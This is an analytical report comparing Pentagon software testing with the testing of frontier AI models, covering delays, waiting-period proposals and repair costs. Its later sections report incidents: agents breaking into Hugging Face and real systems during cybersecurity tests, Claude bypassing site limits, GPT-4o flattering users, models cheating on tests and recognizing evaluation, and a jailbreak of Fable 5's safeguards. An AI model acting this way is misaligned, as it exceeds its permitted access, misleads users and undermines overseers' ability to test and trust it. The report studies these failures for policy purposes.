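In December 2025, GAO recommended that Pentagon programs involve testers from the start, test in repeated cycles and keep asking users for their views. It also recommended digital twins, which are detailed computer models of a particular system. The Pentagon agreed with seven of the 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit, put developers, security staff and IT staff on one team and delivered war-planning software within months, according to *The New Iron Triangle*, an article by the advocacy group Americans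 for Responsible Innovation. The article credits the built-in security work for the speed, but does not compare the project with a similar one that left security until the end.

AI may need updates more often than other software. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the Pentagon's first AI chief, said that updates might come "in hours and days, not months and years", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*. Without updates, he said, a system would become outdated in a war as the enemy learned to corrupt it, and could be worse than no AI. If a test takes longer than the gap between updates, its results will always apply to an old version.

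Updating is still not a substitute for testing. GAO wants testers involved in every cycle. The National Research Council accepted that a full operational test at every stage was unrealistic, and proposed reserving such tests for major upgrades and important new abilities. For smaller changes, it thought developmental tests, component tests and the judgment of users could be enough. By that standard, a developer could reasonably release a minor correction without a full operational test. A new AI model is harder to treat as a minor change, because it can behave differently from the old one on every task.

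### What can make a software repair slow

Before a program can run on a Pentagon network, officials must certify that it is secure, which can take 12 to 18 months, according to Kane and Chaudhry (2026) in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*. Every program needs this authorization before its first use, whether or not the developer has tested it for other faults. If a repair after deployment requires a second review, however, overlap may not save time. In the invented example, with a 60 percent chance of a serious fault, it stops saving time once the second review takes more than about 13 weeks. If that review takes a year, overlap loses an average of 23 weeks.

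Most corrections should not need a review that long. Congress has written into law both continuous authorization and a rule that one military service should accept another's review. But Kane and Chaudhry cite a survey from mid-2026 in which no Pentagon decision-maker reported an authorization that took less than six months. Safety checks can also slow small changes. Every software update to the Navy missile-warning system, for example, needed clearance for flight.

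Integration faults, such as those in the F-35's TR-3 upgrade, appear only when parts work together, so testing a new component alone won't find them. The people who operate a system are among those parts. The Pentagon's research agency DARPA developed a dogfighting program that easily beat a human pilot in simulation. When the agency put it in a real aircraft, the test pilots on board kept switching it off, according to Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security. They often intervened because of the same unusual maneuvers that had impressed researchers in the simulator.

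Every copy of a program has the same errors, so a software fault can affect all users on the same day, whereas a worn part usually fails on one aircraft at a time. Kane and Chaudhry report that during the US campaign against Iran in 2026, commanders used Palantir's Maven Smart System, with Anthropic's Claude model, to generate and prioritize about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. At that rate, a fault that affected 1 percent of targets and took three days to notice and correct would affect 30 targets. The developer could repair the software quickly, but the repair would not undo strikes already carried out.

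### What the Pentagon has changed since 2025

On May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered the testing office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel. The order, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), said redundant functions were affecting the Pentagon's ability to deploy the best systems quickly, and estimated savings of more than $300 million a year. Counts of the office's civilian posts before the cut range from 82, in Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025), to 126, in an August 2026 letter of protest to Hegseth from members of Congress, published by Senator Warren's office (2026).

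By January 2026 the office was back up to 45 authorized civilian posts, according to GAO. But the number of programs it oversees had fallen from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, for several reasons. Some of the remaining staff told GAO that they now covered more programs, or programs in unfamiliar fields. They also went about two months without access to a central store of test data managed by an outside contractor. However, GAO also found that the reorganization had streamlined some of the office's processes.

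Congress has been less consistent. The Stimson Center's *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe* (October 2025) warned that the year's defense bill would roll back some testing requirements. Yet Section 904 of the final law, Public Law 119-60, requires the Secretary of Defense to request enough money each year for the testing office to do its job. The law also authorized a protected environment for testing AI, a team to evaluate it and a committee to oversee it. By August 2026 the Pentagon had missed the deadlines for all three, according to Kane and Chaudhry. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reported that the testing office had also missed a deadline to tell Congress how the cuts had affected its work.

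The most direct change for AI came on January 9, 2026, when the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, issued a memorandum titled *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026). The memorandum set a target of deploying the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release and made this a main criterion for choosing which models to buy. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth listed "test and evaluation" among the areas in which officials should remove "blockers". He also set up a Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by law.

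The board therefore cannot waive the operational tests that the law requires for major weapons. But a chatbot that the Pentagon buys as a service probably doesn't count as a major weapon, so internal policy may be the only rule that requires testing it. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum repeated the one-month target. It also called for standard testing methods and reliable, controllable AI, but Kane and Chaudhry note that it named no office to ensure this and directed no money to the work.

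### Is slowness the greater danger?

Reformers think that waiting is itself dangerous. Hegseth wrote in the January memorandum that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He argued that the military cannot work with models that are months or years old and should give users AI, collect their feedback within days and release updates faster than an enemy can adapt. Graham (2026) reports in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* that the Pentagon's top AI officer described calls to slow AI development as "unilateral disarmament".

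As this argument shows, the break-even formula is incomplete because it measures delay in weeks and omits what soldiers lose by going without a useful tool during that time. But Hegseth did not estimate how long testing takes or how much of the delay it causes. He also listed contracting, hiring, data sharing and security authorization as blockers, and any of these could delay a model even if nobody tested it.

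Schmidt and Guertin (2025), the last two directors of the testing office before the cuts, take the opposite view. In *The Pentagon's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma*, they warn that the military could end up with "shiny new tools that fail when it matters most". They also argue that cutting tests can slow adoption, because commanders hesitate to rely on a system whose limits they don't know. If so, a model could arrive within 30 days and still go unused for important work. They have an obvious interest in defending their former office, and they offer no measurements of this effect. But the dogfighting program is a small example, since the pilots would not let it fly.

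The two sides agree on more than this suggests. Schmidt and Guertin favor automated tests and frequent small updates, and would let frontline units try new software if they could undo the change. Kane and Chaudhry, who share many of their worries, would let the Pentagon grant provisional security approval to models that change often. They would still test separately whether a model does what its vendor claims, and they argue that no model should help choose targets until someone has compared its accuracy with that of human analysts.

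The main disagreement is about which AI systems can safely be used before they are tested. Wallin worries that the Pentagon will move too slowly if it tests a system for personnel paperwork in the same way as a weapon. A clerk can correct a badly completed travel form, so early use does little harm and the developer may learn a lot from it. The case for early use is much weaker for targeting, where users may not notice an error until it has killed someone. Hegseth's memorandum sets the same 30-day target for both.

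### Has the Pentagon gained any time?

No published data yet show whether these changes have saved or lost time. The closest evidence comes from GenAI.mil, a portal that gives military personnel access to commercial AI models. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and officials said ChatGPT, Grok and Claude would soon follow. In June 2026 the Pentagon expected ChatGPT to arrive in early July (Kelley and Konkel, 2026, *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’*). ChatGPT and Grok arrived on August 31 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*).

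ChatGPT was therefore almost two months behind the June estimate. Tucker (2026) reports in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that it arrived after "months of security testing". Testing may have held up the deployment, but the dates don't show whether it caused the delay or ran alongside other work. Claude was delayed instead because Anthropic insisted on contract terms that would bar its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in lethal autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon refused them.

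By late September, GenAI.mil had more than 2 million users in a single week, out of about 3 million people with access. That shows demand for the portal, but not how well the models did the work or how much time users spent correcting their output.

The January memorandum also required first demonstrations of seven leading AI projects within six months. Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that the Pentagon had missed that deadline and had made no statement about the projects' status. ExecutiveGov reported that the Pentagon had chosen 25 companies for its next drone-swarm event, so at least one of the projects was active. The missed deadline does not show that haste caused rework.

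Hegseth did order officials to measure how quickly the projects deploy AI, how much people use it and how it affects their missions. The speed measures will favor overlap whatever happens later, because they stop at the date of first use. To find out whether overlap saves time, the Pentagon would also need to record, for each model version:

- when the vendor released it, when each test began and ended, and when people first used it
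- when it first did a given job at least as well as the people or software it replaced
- when each serious fault appeared, when someone recognized it and when a repair reached users

An experiment would give stronger evidence. The Pentagon could give a new version to randomly chosen units within 30 days, give it to the others only after full testing, and compare the two groups' work over the following year. The Army has already made the kind of accuracy comparison this would require. In 2024 tests by the 18th Airborne Corps, Maven identified objects correctly 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Kane and Chaudhry found no newer public figures, so outsiders can't tell whether two years of updates have made Maven as accurate as the analysts.

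Such evidence may become harder to get. By July 31, 2026, all of the testing office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website, according to Senator Warren's office. GAO also warned that the staff cuts make weapons more likely to reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls" (quoted in Breaking Defense, *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*, 2026). If the number of reported faults falls over the next few years, it will be hard to tell whether the software has improved or testers are finding fewer of its faults.

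## How long does testing hold up a frontier AI model, and what does it hold up?

The Pentagon's 30-day target for adopting new AI models starts when a company releases a model to the public. By then the company may have been using the model for months. Anthropic's researchers began using the first version of Claude Mythos on February 24, 2026, but the company had still not released it publicly four months later, according to *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay that argues against such gaps.

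Testing, or a decision that follows from it, can hold up three different things:

- training the next model
- internal deployment, which is the use of a new model inside the company, including to develop its successor
- public release

How much a delay costs the developer depends heavily on which of these has to wait.

### What each kind of delay costs

Suppose a company trains a new model every four months and tests each one for 28 days. If testing holds up only public release, every model reaches the public 28 days late, and the delay doesn't grow because work on the next model continues during the tests. But if the next training run cannot start until testing ends, the delays add up, and the sixth model finishes training 140 days late.

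A wait before internal deployment usually costs less than its full length, because researchers can carry on with the previous model. If the new model would make research g times as fast, the loss from each wait is roughly:

Progress lost = length of wait × (1 − 1/g)

If a company waits 14 days to use a new model that would speed up its research by 25 percent, it loses 2.8 days of progress. If the model would double the speed of research, the company loses seven days. It loses time again with each new model, and the loss grows as AI does more of the research.

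A delay to public release mainly costs revenue. A company can charge the most for a model while rivals have nothing as good. If rivals catch up in three months, a one-week delay uses up about 8 percent of that period and a four-week delay about 31 percent. Losing revenue can eventually slow research too, since revenue pays for computing power.

But holding back a model can also help a developer stay ahead. Once a model is public, rivals can use it in their own research or train their models on its output, a method called distillation. *Beware delaying public deployment* says this may be the biggest drawback of early release. It still leans toward early release, because a wide gap between internal and public models gives outsiders less warning of what AI can do and gives fewer people access to the best AI. The essay accepts that holding a model back probably reduces misuse in the short term.

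Several existing rules apply at public release. The same essay lists California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a report on catastrophic risks before releasing a frontier model, and New York's RAISE Act, which will require the same from the start of 2027. A company can prepare such a report while its researchers use the model.

### How long do outside testers get?

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects testing times from METR's reports and from system cards, the documents in which companies describe a model and its tests. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research, and a person checked part of it. The table gives the times for models released in 2025 and 2026.

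| Model | Release | Outside tester | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About 1 week |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or 3 weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research | Less than 1 week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
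| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio, which tests for biological risks | 8 days |

The US government's testing center also had about a week to test each of Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. These are only the cases in which someone published a duration, so they may not be typical.

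Outside testers' time with models before launch has fallen since GPT-4o, though not steadily, so the testers who told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks are partly right. In 2024, OpenAI gave outside testers access to versions of GPT-4o for about two and a half months before its launch, far longer than testers got with any later model in the collection. METR had only six days with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, but three weeks with GPT-5 a year later.

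These times show how long companies allowed for testing, which may be less than good tests need. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models, received an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before its launch. It expected to need significant time to develop suitable experiments, so it gave no formal assessment, and Anthropic released the model without one. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most serious risks. That is four weeks, longer than any time in the table.

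The dates also don't show how long testing delayed a release. METR received its first version of GPT-5 on July 10, 2025, and shared preliminary results on August 1. OpenAI released the model on August 7. OpenAI might have released it earlier without METR's testing, or it might have spent those weeks finishing the model anyway.

Extending a one-week test to four weeks would delay a model's release by three weeks if nothing else held it up. Starting the test on an earlier version of the model could reduce the delay, but an early version can differ in important ways from the one the company releases.

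#### What makes testing slow or expensive

Some of the time testing takes is due to testers' limited access to models. Axios reported that outside testers often share a single connection to a model, with a cap on usage, and so cannot run large evaluations before the release date. A developer could shorten those tests by giving testers more access.

Money is also a problem for testers. The head of EquiStamp, a testing company, told Axios that a harder version of one cybersecurity test would require buying details of unpublished software flaws. Each costs $50,000 to $100,000, so a test built on 20 of them would cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone ran it. That is a lot for a small testing company but very little for Anthropic, which raised $81 billion by selling shares to the public in November 2026 (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

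Even with more time and money, testers may miss how a model behaves when it does not think it is being tested. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that models increasingly cheat on tests and recognize when someone is evaluating them.

### Training delays and waiting periods in 2026

The longest delays of 2026 came from decisions to hold models back or improve safeguards, and these delays affected different stages of development. In the table, "no" means a measure did not directly hold up that stage.

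| Measure | Training | Internal use | Public release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic withholds Claude Mythos | No | No | At least four months |
| US government asks OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 | No | No | Customer by customer |
| OpenAI's September halt | About four weeks or less | About four weeks or less | No |
| Anthropic delays its next model | At least six weeks | No | No |
| Anthropic's experimental waiting period | No | 14 days, for improving future models | No |
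| Waiting period proposed for US law | No | 60 to 90 days at first, for improving future models | No |

In June, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to slow the release of GPT-5.6. It wanted to approve access one customer at a time because of security concerns, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). This could reduce OpenAI's sales without stopping its own researchers from using the model.

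#### OpenAI's halts

OpenAI's halts went further. The company first stopped developing its models in July, after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety work.

In late September OpenAI again stopped training its latest models. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to pause again as new problems emerged (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

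OpenAI described its new safeguards on October 23 in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. It had moved frontier training and evaluation into offline environments and used its strongest models to look for ways out of them. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* (2026) reported the same day that the company had resumed reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, and internal use of its most advanced models. The announcements of the halt and the restart were about four weeks apart, so the halt lasted roughly that long or less.

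#### Anthropic's delay and waiting period

Anthropic announced its own delay on November 30. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that it was meant mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy the model.

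Anthropic will try waiting 14 days after it trains a model that "advances the frontier" before using that model to improve the capabilities of future ones, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). The wait could grow over time (*Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself*, The Straits Times, 2026).

In the essay that announced these steps, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed that the law require a similar waiting period. It would start at perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could lengthen it substantially. He wants it to prevent a cycle in which each model builds a stronger one without human understanding.

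OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, responded the same day with *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) should become relative to humans. Lotz reported both companies had acknowledged that slowing down for safety puts a developer at a competitive disadvantage.

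During OpenAI's September halt and Anthropic's six-week delay, both companies were improving safeguards, not just waiting for test results. Delays in weapons programs likewise came more often from fixing faults than from testing. A company can, however, use all of a waiting period for tests. Once a 14-day wait is in place, two weeks of testing add no further delay to the research that the wait covers. Most of the outside tests in the table of testing times would fit within the 14 days, but the European code's 20 business days would not.

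### How much progress would these measures cost?

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates the effects with a mathematical model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
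|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | About 2 months, for 60 to 90 days | About 3.5 to 5 months, for 60 to 90 days | 126 days |

The estimates assume that the wait applies repeatedly as AI improves, so a 14-day wait can delay superintelligence by more than 14 days. The total delay stays fairly small because, as Gould and Bostock explain, researchers keep working with the best model they already have, which is only slightly behind the new one.

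Lifland's median estimate was that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though he thought the true figure was slightly higher. The delay holds up one pretraining run, but other research can continue. By this estimate, a short wait repeated for every model slows progress far more than a longer delay to one training run.

The six weeks may also not have set Anthropic back much if it had other uses for its computers. A commenter on StanislavKrym's (2026) LessWrong post, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, asked whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a sham pause. Neither offered evidence, but a six-week gap between pretraining runs is a six-week delay only if the next run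 would otherwise have started at once.

All these forecasts come from one group's model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Lifland called his estimates for the 60-to-90-day wait highly uncertain. He said they were based on generous assumptions, including that the rule would begin in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model. The delay would be shorter if companies could avoid the wait by releasing improvements too small to count as a new frontier model.

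### Should testing come before internal use?

Tests before public release are the easiest for a developer to accept, because research can continue while they run. But they come too late to prevent harm inside the company. METR warned in January 2025 that staff could misuse an unreleased model, that the model could act against its developers' wishes, and that a thief could steal its weights. METR called for earlier tests and for forecasts of a model's abilities before training. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, went further, writing in a post quoted by Axios that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm".

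One answer is to require a minimum testing time before internal deployment. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes that lawmakers start with 10 days and possibly raise the minimum to 90. The rule would work as follows:

1. During training, the developer saves versions of the model, called checkpoints.
2. It sends an outside auditor a hash of each checkpoint it may want to use. A hash is a short fingerprint that identifies the exact weights.
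3. For the required number of days, the developer may use that checkpoint internally only for safety testing.
4. After that, it may put the checkpoint to wider internal use.

The rule would apply once any version of a new model was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. A developer that wrongly judged its model exempt would face a penalty. In an emergency, the auditor could allow early use of one checkpoint, for example to counter a model that was already causing damage.

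Developers could continue training a checkpoint while its clock ran. annawang considered blocking further training, but thought this would encourage developers to submit fewer checkpoints for testing. Research methods would also keep improving while training was paused, so the next model could make a larger and less predictable jump.

annawang's proposal would block all internal use of a new model except safety testing, whereas Amodei's waiting period would only stop a company from using the model to make future models more capable. *How to pace the US frontier* by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) describes a much longer waiting period for AI research. As annawang quotes it, only AI systems trained at least nine months earlier could conduct or assist that research.

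A fixed period removes one reason to rush a test, since the developer gains nothing by finishing early. But it doesn't ensure that the test is good, and it delays a harmless model as long as a dangerous one. annawang expects that as models improve, longer tests will be needed to find some problems, such as those that appear only when many copies of a model work together or when a model works on a task for a long time. A ten-day period might then delay the developer and still be too short to find these problems.

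### How long are the leads?

Whether these delays matter in a race depends on how far apart the competitors are. Amodei wrote that frontier US companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He therefore called a six-week delay "very substantial". The table compares several delays with those leads, counting "a few months" as three.

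| Delay | Length | Share of a 3-month lead | Share of a 6- to 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-week outside test | 7 days | 8% | 2–4% |
| 20 business days of testing | 28 days | 31% | 8–15% |
| Six-week pretraining delay, at face value | 42 days | 46% | 12–23% |
| Same delay, as Lifland estimates it | 2–3 days | 2–3% | Under 2% |
| 14-day wait for every model, as Gould and Bostock estimate it | 37 days | 41% | 10–20% |
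| 60-day wait for every model, as Gould and Bostock estimate it | 126 days | 138% | 35–69% |

Six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead, which at face value supports Amodei's description. If Lifland is right about how little progress is lost, the description greatly exaggerates the effect on research, though the next model may still reach customers weeks later. If only one company adopted a 60-day wait, it could lose a three-month lead entirely, while the United States as a whole would still be ahead of China. These comparisons assume that the rival does not slow down too. They also compare forecasts about future AI with the leads that Amodei sees today, which may change.

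Amodei has a stake in the question because he runs one of the companies, and a close race makes his six-week delay look like a greater sacrifice. Outside commentators broadly accept that the United States is ahead of China, but disagree about how much delay its lead allows. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the lead is long enough for reasonable precautions. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and that the US lead is "nowhere near that long". Both can be right, because a lead of 6 to 12 months leaves time for weeks of testing but not for a slowdown of several years.

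None of these writers measured the lead by recording when each developer first reached the same capability. Anthropic's essay on AI leadership in 2028 instead emphasizes computing power, in which it says democracies have a substantial lead. More computing power helps a country train better models, but a lead in computing power does not translate directly into months.

Public release dates are also a poor measure of which company is ahead when companies use their models privately first. Suppose one company releases a model in June after using it since February, and a rival releases an equally capable model in June after finishing it in May. The companies would look tied, but the first was three months ahead. For Mythos, Anthropic's gap between private use and public release was at least four months, longer than the lead Amodei describes between US companies, so an outside estimate based on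 release dates could put the wrong company in front.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues argue that slowing US companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have less capable American models to distill and less advanced methods to steal. If so, a six-week delay would reduce the US lead by less than six weeks. The effect would be smaller for Chinese companies that rely less on American models or develop their own methods.

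### What is arriving first worth?

Anthropic's history offers some evidence about the value of an early public release. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations that the company could arguably have seized "the ChatGPT moment" but chose to release its model later, partly to avoid starting a race. He said the choice had "real commercial consequences" but gave no figure, and he has reason to stress what his company gave up for safety.

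But the loss was not permanent. Four years after ChatGPT appeared, Anthropic completed the largest initial public offering on record, and Lotz places it at the forefront of AI development. A developer can therefore miss an important launch and still catch up, though one successful company cannot show that arriving late is usually harmless, since companies that arrived late and failed attract less attention.

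Investors did not seem to regard the November delay as a serious loss either. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026). The shares had fallen below their offering price the week before, so other news or a general recovery may explain some of the rise.

Amodei also values a lead for the influence it brings. He argues that other companies copy a successful rival's safety practices, especially when job candidates say those practices influenced their choice of employer. He admits that this works to some extent even for a company that is not leading, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. He also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz thinks the company makes such sacrifices only some of the time.

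If AI begins to do most AI research, a research lead could matter much more than an early product launch. The company with the best model could then improve it faster than its rivals could improve theirs, so a lead of a few weeks might grow instead of disappearing at the next release. Delaying internal deployment would set the company back more than the same delay would today, while delaying public release might take away little research time. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that AI could not yet build its own successor without people but might be able to soon, so the case for a lead that keeps growing still depends on forecasts.

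## What does it cost to fix an AI model after deployment?

A developer that releases a model early keeps the time it gained only if later repairs don't use it up. A company that runs a model on its own computers can return every user to the previous version within about a day, which no air force can do with a fleet of faulty planes. Returning to the old version stops the harm, but the company still has to produce a new version that works, and that can take much longer.

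### An update that flattered users

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI had run automated tests on the update, had expert staff talk to the model and let a small number of users try it. The automated results generally looked good and the users seemed to like it. Some of the experts said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update, and later called this the wrong decision.

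OpenAI's update reached all users on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days.

Waiting longer would have helped only if OpenAI had also run a different test, but two days of ordinary use exposed the fault. OpenAI concluded that real-world use helps it find subtle problems. Supporters of concurrency make a similar argument about weapons. But the experts' doubts were also a warning, and OpenAI could have investigated them before the release.

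ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and the company did not report losing any. OpenAI had to go without the update's improvements, such as fresher data, until it could build a replacement, and it gave no date for the replacement.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic did not rush Claude Fable 5, which went on sale on June 9. The model added strong safeguards to Mythos, which the company had withheld because of its hacking ability. In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on those safeguards. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats a model's safeguards across a wide range of harmful requests. They found none, although the UK AI Security Institute had made progress toward one, according to InfoQ (2026).

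Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower way around the safeguards. On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government responded with export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched Fable 5 off for everyone. Willison (2026) ran a script to detect the shutdown and lost access at 9:59 p.m. Eastern time that day.

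Fable 5 returned on July 1, after 19 days. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier also blocked harmless requests more often during routine programming, so the fix made the product somewhat worse for honest users.

It is debatable whether this fault was serious. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including some of its competitors', could identify the same software flaws. That finding serves Anthropic's interests, but if it is correct, most of the 19 days were due to the government's order. Without the order, Anthropic could probably have added the classifier while people kept using the model. The Pentagon's security reviews can slow software repairs in the same way.

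Anthropic does not seem to have suffered a lasting competitive setback. The government was also slowing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 that month, and Anthropic still completed its record share sale in November.

Anthropic took only a day to address a second problem with Fable 5. It had secretly limited the model's usefulness for AI research, and it walked back the policy the day after launch, according to Goldman (2026).

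### An early release that paid off

ChatGPT is the clearest example of a successful early release. OpenAI launched it in late 2022, while Anthropic held back its own model. Less than three years later, ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, and its name had become shorthand for the arrival of AI chatbots. Its early versions made many mistakes, but OpenAI could correct them while people used the product.

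The case shows that being first can be very valuable. It is weaker evidence about testing, because nobody has published an estimate of how long more testing would have delayed ChatGPT. A few extra weeks might have made no difference to its success.

### When a test causes the accident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The incident shows that testing can itself do damage and cause delay. It was not a failure of early release, because OpenAI had deliberately left off the safeguards it uses in public products.

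A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on June 27, but the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Stopping the evaluation then would have cost OpenAI far less than what followed.

| Consequence for OpenAI | Time or cost |
|---|---|
| Pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
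| Hold on its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until August 28, 38 days after OpenAI announced the break-in |
| Delay to parts of the development and release of its next model, Astra | Several weeks |
| Computing power for the investigation | $4 million to $15 million, by outside estimates |
| New monitoring | About 20% on top of the computing power used to run the monitored models |

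The monitoring uses computing power for as long as it continues. If OpenAI had no spare computers, a job that consisted entirely of running models would take 36 days with monitoring instead of 30. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

Only part of this delay came from the break-in. OpenAI had also found that Astra, which was not involved in the break-in, might be able to carry out very serious cyberattacks, and its policy required stronger safeguards for such a model. The company told reporters that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*).

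Some of the delay also went to fixing a fault that the evaluation had revealed. OpenAI afterward built a test modeled on the incident. Without the usual safeguards, its existing model GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach forbidden targets in 56 percent of trials, while Astra never did, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Blaming testing for all the time spent on repairs would be misleading, as the Pentagon's testing office argued about weapons. But the damage to Hugging Face, and the work of investigating it, came from how OpenAI ran the original evaluation.

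#### Anthropic's evaluations

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own records. On July 23, Anthropic found signs that Claude models had reached the internet during cybersecurity tests, and it stopped all such tests the same day. Three models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems, in incidents that dated back to April, about three months before Anthropic noticed the fault.

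The tests had resumed by August 31, so the pause lasted at most 39 days. Anthropic also suspended the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Anthropic gave METR at least eight weeks to conduct an independent investigation, though an investigation need not delay other work.

In October, Anthropic reported that Claude had submitted real forms and worked around website restrictions during tests and internal use. It then cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations (Southern 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). This makes the tests safer but probably less realistic, so a model that behaves well on a copy of the internet could still misbehave on the real one. In weapons terms, Anthropic moved from something like operational testing toward developmental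 testing.

These pauses may have changed the race less than their length suggests, because OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down that summer. In *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, Nolan (2026) described each company as trying to look careful without slowing so much that it lost customers to a rival. Google and other competitors could still have gained on both.

#### California's lawsuit

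The legal consequences lasted longer than the pauses. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of OpenAI in September and sued the company on November 16. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI developer has found (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

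Bonta wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If the court counted each of the roughly 80 incidents in the complaint as one violation, the total would be about $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The total could be far higher if the court counted each person misled. Bonta also wants any profits from the practices he calls illegal and an order changing how OpenAI works, which could slow the company's future training. The court has not ruled.

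### Are AI repairs faster than weapons retrofits?

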